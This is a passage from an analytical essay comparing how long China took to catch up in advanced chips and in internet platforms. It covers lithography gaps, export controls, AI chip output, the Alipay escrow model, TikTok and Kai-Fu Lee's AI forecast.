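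The targets were unrealistic, so missing them is a poor measure of how much the industry grew. China's share of world capacity for older types of logic chip, used in cars and household appliances, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. But the commission's figures show that sixty years after entering the industry, Chinese firms had not won a majority of their overall home chip market, let alone a technical lead in the most advanced chips.

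### The gap in each part of the industry

Manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking after a length in nanometres (nm), most recently 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm. The length no longer corresponds to the size of any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits.

| Segment | China's position in late 2026 | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Capable designers, but weak finished AI chips | Four years in AI chips, less in design skill |
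| Fabrication | 7 nm class at SMIC | Three generations, or seven years |
| Flash memory | World-class products from YMTC | Little or none |
| Memory for AI chips | Similar to Nvidia's of late 2023 | Three years |
| Etching, cleaning and deposition tools | World-class products | Small |
| Lithography tools | Proven only for old generations | Years in deep ultraviolet, a decade or more in extreme ultraviolet |
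| Materials | Growing domestic supply of silicon wafers | Hard to date, longest in materials for extreme ultraviolet |

According to Tom's Hardware, chip design has made the most impressive progress. Before US controls, designers at Huawei, Alibaba and other companies learned with American software and had TSMC make their chips. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) reported that analysts thought the design and features of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone were within 18 to 24 months of its competitors. AI chips are further behind. Somala and Bye (2026) calculated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 has half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Much of that gap comes from fabrication, because a process that packs fewer transistors onto the silicon limits what even a good designer can achieve.

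Among Chinese memory makers, YMTC produces flash storage that Tom's Hardware considers world-class, and CXMT produces DRAM in large volumes. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and sits beside the processor. Specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* allow a rough comparison. Huawei's AI chip due in late 2026 has 144 gigabytes of fast memory that moves 4.0 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 had 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second in late 2023, and Nvidia's newest chip has twice the H200's memory capacity and four times its memory speed.

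Materials are the segment in which it is hardest to predict when China will catch up. The government wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of the country's silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, in 2026. But suppliers of light-sensitive coatings for the most advanced chips can't prove their products in production without the machines that China lacks.

### SMIC's process and the search for extreme-ultraviolet light

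Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths no shorter than 193 nm, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never been able to sell them to China.

SMIC gets around this with multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another with DUV light. This takes more steps, costs more and creates more chances for errors, but SMIC has developed three successive 7 nm-class processes this way. It uses the newest, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. A teardown showed that the chip has denser circuits than before but is still much less efficient than foreign rivals, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee,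 2026).

In 2019, the most advanced chips in commercial production were 7 nm. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips and plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm ones in 2028, according to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*. SMIC is therefore about seven years and three generations behind. Some analysts place its best process between 7 and 5 nm, which would narrow the gap slightly.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine (summarised in Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished the prototype in early 2025 using parts from older foreign machines. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

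The light source is only part of the problem. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of over 15 watts, but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, sources in ASML's early machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. ASML's machines reached 250 watts, enough for mass production, in about 2018. At the same pace, Langdao would reach that level in the early 2030s. It is probably further behind than this comparison suggests, because it seems to measure its light where the machine generates it, while ASML measures it after some has been lost in the mirrors. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, which ASML buys from Carl Zeiss in Germany.

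In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China could build a single working EUV system but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. He noted that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. South Korean chipmakers would gain from a long delay, but Nikon and Canon's failure is strong evidence for his view, since both had decades of experience and faced no export controls.

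### Why chips are so hard to copy

To catch up in chips, a latecomer has to improve faster than the leaders, who introduce a new generation every two to three years. Suppose the leaders take two and a half years per generation, and a company two generations behind takes two. In ten years the leaders advance four generations and the latecomer advances five, which halves the gap, so closing it takes twenty years. If the latecomer takes three years per generation, it falls further behind even though it keeps improving. Project 908 took eight years, long enough for the leaders to advance about three generations.

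The latecomer must also achieve a good yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose an experienced factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a newer one has 0.3. On a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, their yields are about 90% and 74%, which both can live with. On an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, they are 55% and 17%. If a wafer has room for 90 such chips, the experienced factory gets about 49 good ones and the newer factory 15, for much the same cost per wafer. Companies can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the example shows why SMIC could supply Huawei's phones more easily than its AI business. Huawei plans to make its AI chips larger to compensate for their less dense circuits, which makes the yield problem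 worse.

Factories raise yields by finding the cause of each defect and adjusting hundreds of steps that affect one another. Little of the knowledge this requires is in manuals. Tom's Hardware argues that Chinese lithography companies can no longer make large advances by hiring foreign specialists or copying established methods, and will have to improve their machines one version at a time.

Chinese chipmakers also lack competing foreign suppliers to bargain with. China's railway ministry obtained fast trains because four companies competed for its orders, and solar firms could choose among many toolmakers. Advanced chipmaking relies on specialist companies in several allied countries for products such as Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors, Japanese materials and American design software. Some of these companies have no equal elsewhere. Their governments can also block sales that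 the companies want to make.

### Before and after the controls of 2022

China was behind long before the United States imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Foreign companies supplied roughly 90% of China's chips in the late 2010s, and China missed its 2020 targets two years before those controls. Kennedy writes in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* that decades of industrial policy for chips had produced little progress. These failures came from slow planning, weak links between research and production, and the difficulty of the technology.

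US restrictions began before 2022, though. Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. These measures probably account for much of SMIC's present position. Its 7 nm process reached a mass-market phone in 2023, about four years after 7 nm had been the frontier. SMIC has since improved that process while TSMC has moved to more advanced ones, and the gap has grown to about seven years. Industry experts told The Korea Herald that EUV is practically indispensable below 7 nm, so a ban on EUV should have its greatest effect there.

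Export controls explain much less of China's lag in chipmaking tools than its lag in chipmaking itself. If ASML had been free to sell EUV machines to SMIC, SMIC might now be close to the frontier, but it would be using Dutch machines. Chinese lithography companies would probably be no better than they are, and might well have had fewer customers.

### How many AI chips China makes

Somala and Bye of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips would provide about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Epoch AI does not sell chips, but it has taken money from OpenAI for one of its benchmarks.

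Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and argues for stricter controls, so it has an interest in showing that controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also argues for keeping the controls, projected that the best American chips would go from being five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by 2027. All these estimates rely partly on chipmakers' published plans, so they confirm each other less than they seem to.

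Huawei's AI chip shipments in 2024 and 2025 overstate what Chinese factories could make, because many of the chips came from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its work to investors and the chip industry, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

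Memory now limits China more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia an overall lead of about 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Epoch AI therefore thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's if it had only Chinese HBM.

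Within China, the two companies' shipments are much closer. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips and 572,000 Huawei ones shipped there in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's shipments were down 44% from a year earlier. These figures count chips, not computing power, and IDC didn't say whether they included smuggled ones. If the figures are right, Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 chips in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year.

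The leaders of Nvidia and Huawei have both claimed that Nvidia is doing worse than this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in spring 2026 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed in September that Huawei's AI chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Both have a motive for saying so, since Huang wants Washington to relax the controls and Xu wants customers to see Huawei as the safe choice. But Xu also said that Huawei couldn't meet demand even at home and had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

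### Do controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of export controls say the controls have kept China short of compute, which helps American companies stay ahead in AI models. Anthropic cites Chinese AI executives who name the chip shortage as a main constraint. It also denies that the controls provoked China's drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing set up its chip fund and the Made in China 2025 plan years before the controls began.

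Opponents answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Huang says they forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. China-US Focus reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended selling China some American chips by arguing that its developers would become "addicted" to American technology. ASML's finance chief has warned that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools. Nvidia and ASML would both profit from looser rules, though the argument may still be right.

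SMIC's results give some support to the argument that export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. The company used 68% of its capacity in early 2023 and almost 94% in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 36% from a year earlier to $3.01 billion. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes the growth mainly to the controls. But SMIC said that most of the new demand was for supporting chips, such as those that manage power in data centres. These don't need its most advanced process, so the growth is weak evidence that China is catching up in the most advanced chips. Beijing itself has also pushed companies to use domestic suppliers, and it requires them to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows.

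Both sides can be right, because the controls have reduced the compute China can obtain and also raised the Chinese share of what it buys. They probably changed companies' behaviour more than the government's. Beijing already wanted Chinese chips in 2014, but Huawei kept using TSMC because TSMC was better, and SMIC preferred proven foreign tools. Now both companies have to help their Chinese suppliers improve. The investment firm Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Most of that growth can come from tools that China already makes well. To make up for the compute it has lost, China would also need EUV machines in mass production, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese ones until after 2030.

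## How did Chinese internet companies go from copying to originating?

Copying a website requires no lithography machines and little of the tacit knowledge that Chinese chipmakers have struggled to acquire. A competitor can study the product by using it, and a few programmers can build something similar in months. Chinese internet companies started by copying in the late 1990s, and twenty years later American companies were copying them.

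### Four copies and their delays

| Original | Launch | Chinese copy | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICQ | November 1996 | Tencent's messenger, now QQ | February 1999 | 2 years 3 months |
| eBay | September 1995 | Taobao | May 2003 | 7 years 8 months |
| Facebook | February 2004 | Xiaonei, later Renren | December 2005 | 1 year 10 months |
| Groupon | November 2008 | Meituan | March 2010 | 1 year 4 months |

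ICQ was an instant messenger from an Israeli company, which the American firm AOL bought in 1998. Tencent (1999) announced its own messenger under the name OICQ. Tencent changed the name after AOL objected. The messenger was free, and Tencent's 2004 share prospectus describes how the company made money by selling users extras and mobile services.

The figure for eBay overstates the delay because Taobao wasn't the first Chinese copy. EachNet, which eBay later bought to enter China, opened in 1999, about four years after eBay. If we count EachNet instead of Taobao, the delay shrinks with each newer original, from about four years to 16 months. But these are four famous pairs, and a wider sample might not show such a consistent trend.

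Wang Xing built both Xiaonei and Meituan. He left a doctoral programme in Delaware and copied a successful American start-up in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2010, which earned him the nickname "The Cloner", according to a book extract on Bookmate. Xiaonei matched Facebook pixel for pixel, as TechNode (2019) recounts, but Wang ran short of money and sold it for $2 million. The buyer renamed it Renren, and in 2011 the site still resembled Facebook so closely that the company warned investors in its share prospectus about possible patent claims, Fortune (2011) reported.

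Meituan began as one of more than 5,000 Chinese copies of Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for local businesses. It stood out by automatically refunding customers whose vouchers expired unused. It also spent little on advertising, since its competitors were already teaching the public what group buying was. Meituan then sold other services to the same customers, adding film tickets in 2012, hotel bookings and food delivery in 2013, and travel in 2014, according to Meituan Dianping's *歷史、重組及企業架構* (2018), the company history in its prospectus. By 2019 it had over 60% of the Chinese food delivery market. A Chinese profile of the company, paraphrased by TechNode, still listed a lack of real innovation among its weaknesses.

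### How escrow made strangers trust each other

Taobao departed from eBay's model within months. After it opened in May 2003, people called its hotline but few bought anything. Buyers would not pay before they had the goods, and sellers did not want to ship before they had talked to the buyer, according to TechNode (2018). American shoppers could check a seller's ratings on eBay and dispute a charge on their credit card, but few Chinese shoppers had credit cards.

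An invented example shows how mistrust stops trade. A phone costs 1,000 yuan and is worth 1,200 to the buyer. She gains 200 if the seller is honest and loses 1,000 if he keeps her money and sends nothing. If a share p of sellers cheat, her average gain is

200 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 200 − 1,200p

This is negative once more than one seller in six cheats, so she can be right to stay away even when most sellers are honest.

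Taobao launched Alipay in October 2003 to solve this problem. Alipay used an arrangement called escrow. The buyer pays Alipay, which tells the seller that it has the money. The seller ships the phone, the buyer checks it, and only then does Alipay pay the seller. The buyer no longer risks losing her 1,000 yuan to a seller who ships nothing, and the seller is safer too, because the buyer has already paid. O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market* explains that PayPal, by contrast, passed the money to the merchant as soon as the buyer ordered.

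Other kinds of buyer protection can backfire by attracting sellers who plan to cheat. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) found this in a model of a marketplace that protects buyers to make them more trusting. Transactions from EachNet's early years were consistent with the model, since stronger protection led to less favourable evaluations. Escrow limits the problem by withholding payment until the buyer is satisfied, though a buyer can still fail to spot a good fake.

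Alipay took escrow, an old idea familiar from house sales, and made it routine for cheap goods. A consultant quoted in Dawn's *How Alibaba unlocked the door to online shopping in china* (2013) mostly credited Alipay and the customer reviews on Taobao for the growth of Chinese online shopping. Alipay's owner also began lending to Taobao's merchants in 2010, according to TechNode (2014).

*Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China* puts less weight on Alipay than on Taobao's free service and its built-in chat, which let buyers question sellers and haggle before paying. eBay offered Skype as a separate program. Of 500 eBay sellers the researchers checked, only about a quarter listed a Skype name, and about 5% of those, or about seven sellers, were online at the busiest time of the evening. The researchers interviewed only ten users, but the market figures are consistent with their explanation. eBay gave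 up its separate Chinese business in December 2006, and in 2007 Taobao had 83.9% of the market for sales between consumers.

Taobao could afford to charge nothing because its parent company, Alibaba, had raised money from foreign investors, including SoftBank of Japan and later Yahoo. American investors also paid for much of the expansion of China's solar industry in the same years.

### Products without a foreign model

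The next generation of Chinese products drew on foreign ideas but had no single foreign service to imitate. Tencent launched WeChat in January 2011 as a phone messenger, a kind of app that already existed. It then added features and dropped those that failed. In 2017 it introduced mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat without installation. A diner can scan a code on a restaurant table, read the menu, order and pay without leaving WeChat. Google had announced a similar feature for Android in 2016, but WeChat made using such apps an everyday habit.

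Payment by QR code also combined existing technology in a new way. The Japanese company Denso Wave invented QR codes in 1994 to track car parts. Alipay brought them to shop payments in 2011, and WeChat added its own payment service in 2013. A street seller prints a code that identifies her account, and the customer scans it, enters the amount and confirms. The seller doesn't need a card terminal. In 2016 people sent about $1.7 trillion through Alipay and $1.2 trillion through WeChat, roughly ten times PayPal's volume, according to figures in Marketplace Pulse's *Why Amazon and eBay Lost in China*.

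ByteDance launched the video app Douyin in September 2016 and its international version, TikTok, a year later. Facebook's feed had relied mainly on a person's friends and the pages they followed, but Douyin shows videos by strangers, chosen by software that predicts what each viewer will watch. Short videos make the prediction easier because viewers react to more of them. Half an hour of 15-second clips gives the software 120 reactions to learn from, compared with one from a half-hour programme. Vine had popularised very short videos in 2013, and YouTube already used software to recommend videos, but ByteDance was new in building the whole product around the recommendations.

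Pinduoduo, founded in 2015, offers two prices for each product, one for buying alone and a lower one for buying as a team. A shopper who wants the lower price sends a link to friends, usually on WeChat, and everyone gets the discount if enough people join in time. Groupon gathered buyers for a deal it had chosen, whereas Pinduoduo's customers do much of its advertising by recruiting each other. In 2020 about 788 million people bought something on Pinduoduo, slightly more than on Alibaba's Chinese sites.

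The clothing seller Shein and Pinduoduo's foreign shopping app, Temu, took Chinese retail abroad. Shein orders perhaps 100 or 200 copies of a new design and quickly reorders what sells, a faster version of what the Spanish chain Zara had done. Temu opened in the United States in September 2022. At first, manufacturers sent goods to its warehouses, and Temu set prices and arranged delivery. Both companies' early growth was partly due to an American rule that exempted parcels worth up to $800 from duty, which Washington stopped applying to Chinese parcels in May 2025.

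### When American companies copied back

American companies could copy as quickly as Chinese ones once a competitor threatened their business. In November 2018 Facebook released Lasso, an imitation of TikTok, three months after ByteDance had merged TikTok with Musical.ly, a Chinese-made app already popular with American teenagers. Lasso failed, but Facebook tried again with Instagram Reels in August 2020, and YouTube followed with Shorts. In November 2024 Amazon opened Haul, a section of cheap goods with slow delivery, much like Temu.

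These imitations are good evidence that Chinese companies lead in particular products. By the usual milestones, Chinese companies entered the industry with Tencent's messenger in 1999 and had a majority of the home market in consumer marketplaces by 2007. They set the pace in short video by about 2018, nearly twenty years after entry. But they do not lead the world market for internet services as a whole. American companies still run the main search engines, social networks and cloud services in most other countries. The claim reported by The Wire China, that Chinese platforms passed their American peers, is therefore true of some products and of the Chinese market, but not of the whole industry.

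### Protection, competition and phones

China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. According to Renren's annual report for 2011, foreign companies could own no more than half of a Chinese internet service provider and could not invest in online cultural businesses at all. Foreigners could finance Chinese internet companies more easily than they could compete with them, because they could invest through firms like Renren, a Cayman Islands company that controlled its Chinese affiliates by contract.

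Protection explains little about the earliest victories. eBay was free to operate in China and bought the market leader, but still lost. Marketplace Pulse makes the same point about Amazon and blames both failures on misreading Chinese customers. Xiaonei had more than three years to build its lead before China blocked Facebook. Protection mattered much more for WeChat and Douyin. They grew in China without serious competition from Facebook, WhatsApp or YouTube, so nobody knows how they would have fared against them.

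The censors also hurt Chinese companies. In 2009 they closed Fanfou, Wang Xing's copy of Twitter, which had attracted more than two million users, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhang Yiming, one of the few employees who left during the long closure, later founded ByteDance.

Protection made the state-owned carmakers with foreign partners complacent, but competition among Chinese internet companies kept them from becoming complacent in their own protected market. Renren's chief executive called the market "more competitive than the U.S.", and Fortune (2012) agreed with him. Tencent was the largest company in both messaging and online games, and Renren had moved into video and group buying. Renren soon suffered from this competition. In its report for 2011, it claimed 147 million activated users and predicted that a competitor would struggle to match its network quickly. WeChat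 was a year old at the time, and by January 2013 it had 300 million users. Renren sold its social network in 2018 for about $60 million in cash and shares.

The shift to mobile phones was another cause. Renren reported that the share of its active users who logged in by phone rose from 30% in December 2010 to 37.5% in December 2011, while users of its smartphone apps increased from 1.4 million to 8.5 million. NTU's *China Has Blazed a Trail for Trust in E-commerce* puts mobile internet penetration at 25% in 2013 and 68% in 2016. Many of these people had never owned a computer or a credit card, so WeChat and Alipay had no established habits to displace. This gave newcomers a window of opportunity. But people in India and Indonesia also went online mainly by phone, and no company in either country built an equivalent of TikTok. Phones created the demand, and fierce competition in a huge market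 gave Chinese companies the experience and money to meet it.

TikTok, Shein and Temu are the best evidence that protection from foreign competition does not fully explain the success of Chinese internet companies, because they won customers in countries where American companies could compete freely. Foreign governments have since put up barriers to them. India banned TikTok in 2020, and a 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it.

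### What China did not originate

Chinese companies built these products on foreign technology. Their apps ran on Apple's and Google's phone operating systems. Huawei developed its own, HarmonyOS, but released it only after US restrictions cut off its access to Google's services. Amazon established the business of renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, three years before Alibaba started its cloud business, and Google published many of the methods for spreading work across thousands of machines.

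ByteDance's recommendations depend on deep learning, in which software made of many layers of simple units learns patterns from examples. Researchers in North America and Europe did most of the founding work. A team in Toronto showed in 2012 how well the method could recognise images, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. An important exception came in 2015, when four Chinese researchers at the Beijing laboratory of Microsoft, an American company, invented residual networks, which made it possible to train systems with many more layers and became standard.

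The platforms therefore show that Chinese companies can originate products and business models, which is more than their critics expected. They provide much less evidence about whether China would have produced the underlying science without drawing on foreign research.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

Kai-Fu Lee based the most influential forecast of Chinese success in AI on the country's internet platforms. He had run Google China before founding a venture-capital firm, and he published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that AI had moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation. The main algorithms were widely known, so success now depended on speed, execution, capital and data. He thought China had the edge in all four. Its entrepreneurs had learned to work extremely hard in a market full of copycats, and its people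 did almost everything on their phones, which produced detailed records of their behaviour.

Lee accepted that Google probably had more users than Tencent, but argued that data from one country could be more useful than data from many, and that Tencent knew more about each person because WeChat covered so much of daily life. In a talk reported by NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he predicted that China could pass the United States in AI for business in as little as two years. Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) noted that he was investing in Chinese start-ups, which gave him a stake in the argument.

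Jeffrey Ding disagreed at the time, telling Klotz in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* that China trailed the United States on every measure except access to data. China had 4% of the world hardware market, compared with 50% for the United States, and half as many AI start-ups. Ding thought observers were generalizing from a few strong fields, such as facial recognition.

Large language models showed that discovery had not ended, so Lee was wrong on the most important point. He repeated his thesis to Project Syndicate in May 2020, the same month OpenAI published GPT-3, a model that could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Lee was right that anyone could read about the basic algorithm, since Google had published it. But researchers still had to discover how much such a system would improve with size and how to make it follow instructions.

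He was also wrong about which data would matter. A customer's lunch orders help an app predict her next one, but a language model learns almost nothing from them about writing a program or explaining a contract. Language models learned mainly from text, and the open web has far more of it in English than in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outsiders can't easily collect it. Capital and computing hardware, which Ding had taken into account, turned out to favour the United States.

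Lee's account of implementation has held up better. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That was faster than any of the four early copies, although a similar product may not perform as well. Lee founded a language-model company that year, and its first model used essentially the same architecture as one Meta had published. His forecast assumed that the leaders had stopped making important discoveries, but in 2018 they hadn't.

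### The crackdown

Chinese regulators gave Lee's supporters a possible excuse. In November 2020 they stopped Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, from listing on the stock market two days before trading was due to begin. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had publicly criticised financial regulation shortly before. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on competing sites. That July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed in New York, and the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit on core school subjects. In October regulators fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan.

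The campaign, which came between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, frightened investors and made founders more cautious, and it may well have delayed Chinese companies. But the forecast still fails, because GPT-3 appeared before the crackdown began. The crackdown also didn't stop Chinese work on large models. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as GPT-3, though size alone did not make it better.

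The platforms are now among China's main AI developers. Alibaba's *More Than Two Decades of Track Record of Innovation* reports that its Qwen assistant passed 300 million monthly users in February 2026 and gained access to Taobao's whole catalogue in May. In August Alibaba issued HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for more AI.

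## How long did catching up take, counting the failures?

Chinese internet companies took about twenty years to go from copying an instant messenger to leading in short video. Chinese chipmakers have worked three times as long and still trail. The table gives dates for these two industries and for the four that China came to lead. The figures in brackets are years since entry, and a plus sign means the wait had not ended by 2026.

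| Industry | Entry | Home-market majority | World-market lead | Technical lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | 2004 | 2009 (5) | 2010 (6) | 2017 (13) |
| Solar panels | 2002 | Hardly any early home market | 2008 (6) | About 2022 (20) |
| Electric vehicles | 2009 | 2009 (0) or 2023 (14) | 2015 (6) | 2023 (14) |
| Telecoms equipment | 1983 | 2000 (17) in exchanges, 2009 (26) in mobile | 2013 (30) | 2019 (36) |
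| Internet platforms | 1999 | 2007 (8) in marketplaces | Not overall (27+) | 2018 (19) in short video only |
| Advanced chips | 1965 | No (61+) | No (61+) | No (61+) |

Most of the dates for technical leads are estimates and could be off by a few years. Electric vehicles have two dates for a home-market majority because the sources disagree. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts Chinese companies' share at roughly 91% in 2024, which fits a majority from the start. Rhodium Group puts it at almost 52% in 2023, up from 35.8% in 2020, which would mean they gained a majority only recently. But Rhodium also puts BYD's share alone at almost 35% in the first eight months of 2024, so its total for all Chinese companies looks low.

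China's rail, solar and electric vehicle industries each took six years to lead the world market, while telecoms took thirty. The three matching times are probably a coincidence. Train and car makers took the lead by supplying customers at home, and solar firms did it by exporting to Germany.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The thirteen years for high-speed rail start with the first technology tenders in 2004, so they measure how long Chinese firms needed to improve on a foreign design once they had it. Chinese factories had been working on fast trains since the 1990s. Counting from 1995 makes it 22 years, which includes the decade in which they tried to manage without a foreign design.

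The time other industries took to catch up also depends on the starting date. Electric vehicles took 22 years instead of 14 if we count from the 2001 research project. Telecoms took 28 instead of 36 if we count from the first Chinese-designed digital exchange. Solar took over fifty years if the few panels of the late 1960s count as entry.

The choice of end point matters about as much. Counting only until China took the world-market lead shortens the figure by seven years for rail, 14 for solar, eight for electric vehicles and six for telecoms. Depending on the start and end points, high-speed rail took anywhere from five to 22 years. The overtaking prediction concerns the technical lead, so the shortest figures don't apply to it.

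### What the indices measure

Dating a technical lead takes judgement, which several organisations have tried to replace with a more systematic method. Rhodium Group assessed Made in China 2025 by whether China had come to import less and depend less on foreign companies, and whether its own companies could compete abroad and led in technology.

Falling imports don't necessarily mean independence from foreign companies. In 2022 imports met only about 40% of Chinese demand for CT scanners, but foreign companies had roughly 80% of the market because they had moved production to China. Success at home doesn't guarantee success abroad either. Chinese suppliers dominate the home market for car antennas but have yet to break into foreign markets. Rhodium found that China had done best at reducing imports, but that outcome is the weakest evidence of who makes the best product.

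ITIF compared Chinese companies with the world's leaders more directly, by reviewing the literature on ten industries and consulting experts. In 2024 it rated China ahead in nuclear power and level in electric vehicles and batteries. It rated China near the lead in robotics, displays, AI and quantum computing, and behind in chips, machine tools, chemicals and biopharmaceuticals.

ITIF also picked 44 Chinese companies at random from a European list of the world's 2,500 largest research spenders and scored each from 1, a pure copier, to 10, ahead of the world. The average score was 6, or perhaps two years behind. Random choice keeps famous companies from dominating the sample. But only companies that grew large make the list, so the sample still leaves out those that tried and failed.

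The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) ranks countries in 74 technologies by how many of the most-cited 10% of scientific papers they produced over five years. In its latest edition, covering 2021 to 2025, China came first in 69. Between 2003 and 2007, China led in only three of 64 technologies, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. ASPI also rates 41 technologies as being at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, which means that China publishes over three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

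ASPI says the count measures research effort, which points to future technology rather than a country's present level. China has just taken first place in the count for natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, although the best American models were still ahead this spring. The results also depend on which technologies the count includes. Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, notes in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that China is more likely to lead research in new technologies than in established fields such as chips.

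China looks weaker when measured by company research spending than by papers. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Catching Up in Advanced Industry R&D* (2026) found that American companies still outspent Chinese ones across nine advanced industries, though by a shrinking margin. Rhodium reports that Chinese manufacturers spent 1.55% of operating income on research in 2022, compared with 5.1% for American ones.

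Patents are the easiest measure to inflate, because Chinese officials reward companies for filing them. Rhodium therefore also uses applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which companies file to seek protection in many countries and which usually cover more valuable inventions. China's share of these rose by over four percentage points between 2015 and 2020 in electric vehicles, new materials, electronics and robotics. Scott Kennedy, whose criticism ITIF summarises, pointed out that Chinese patents earned very little in licence fees, which suggests few foreign companies needed them.

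A forecaster could use industrial robots as a case of Chinese dominance or of Chinese weakness, depending on which of these measures they chose. ASPI counts advanced robotics among the technologies at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, and ITIF rates China near the lead. Chinese companies held just over half of their home market in 2024. But the main home-grown makers, Estun, Siasun and EFORT, each have less than 2% of the world market by value. The only Chinese-owned company in the world's top five is Kuka, a German firm that the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought in 2016.

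Rhodium also asked foreign companies when they expected Chinese competitors in their fields to catch up, and 62% said within 5 to 10 years. Carmakers expected it soonest or thought it had already happened, while half of the respondents in integrated circuits expected it to take over ten years. These companies know the products well, but they belong to the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies Washington and published the study, and some may gain from appearing threatened. On the other hand, executives who sold China its first high-speed trains wrongly thought serious competition might be decades away. The answers also give only the time remaining. If the 62% are right, many of these industries will have taken 15 to 20 years counting only from the 2015 plan, and most of them began long before that.

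### Ten sectors named in advance

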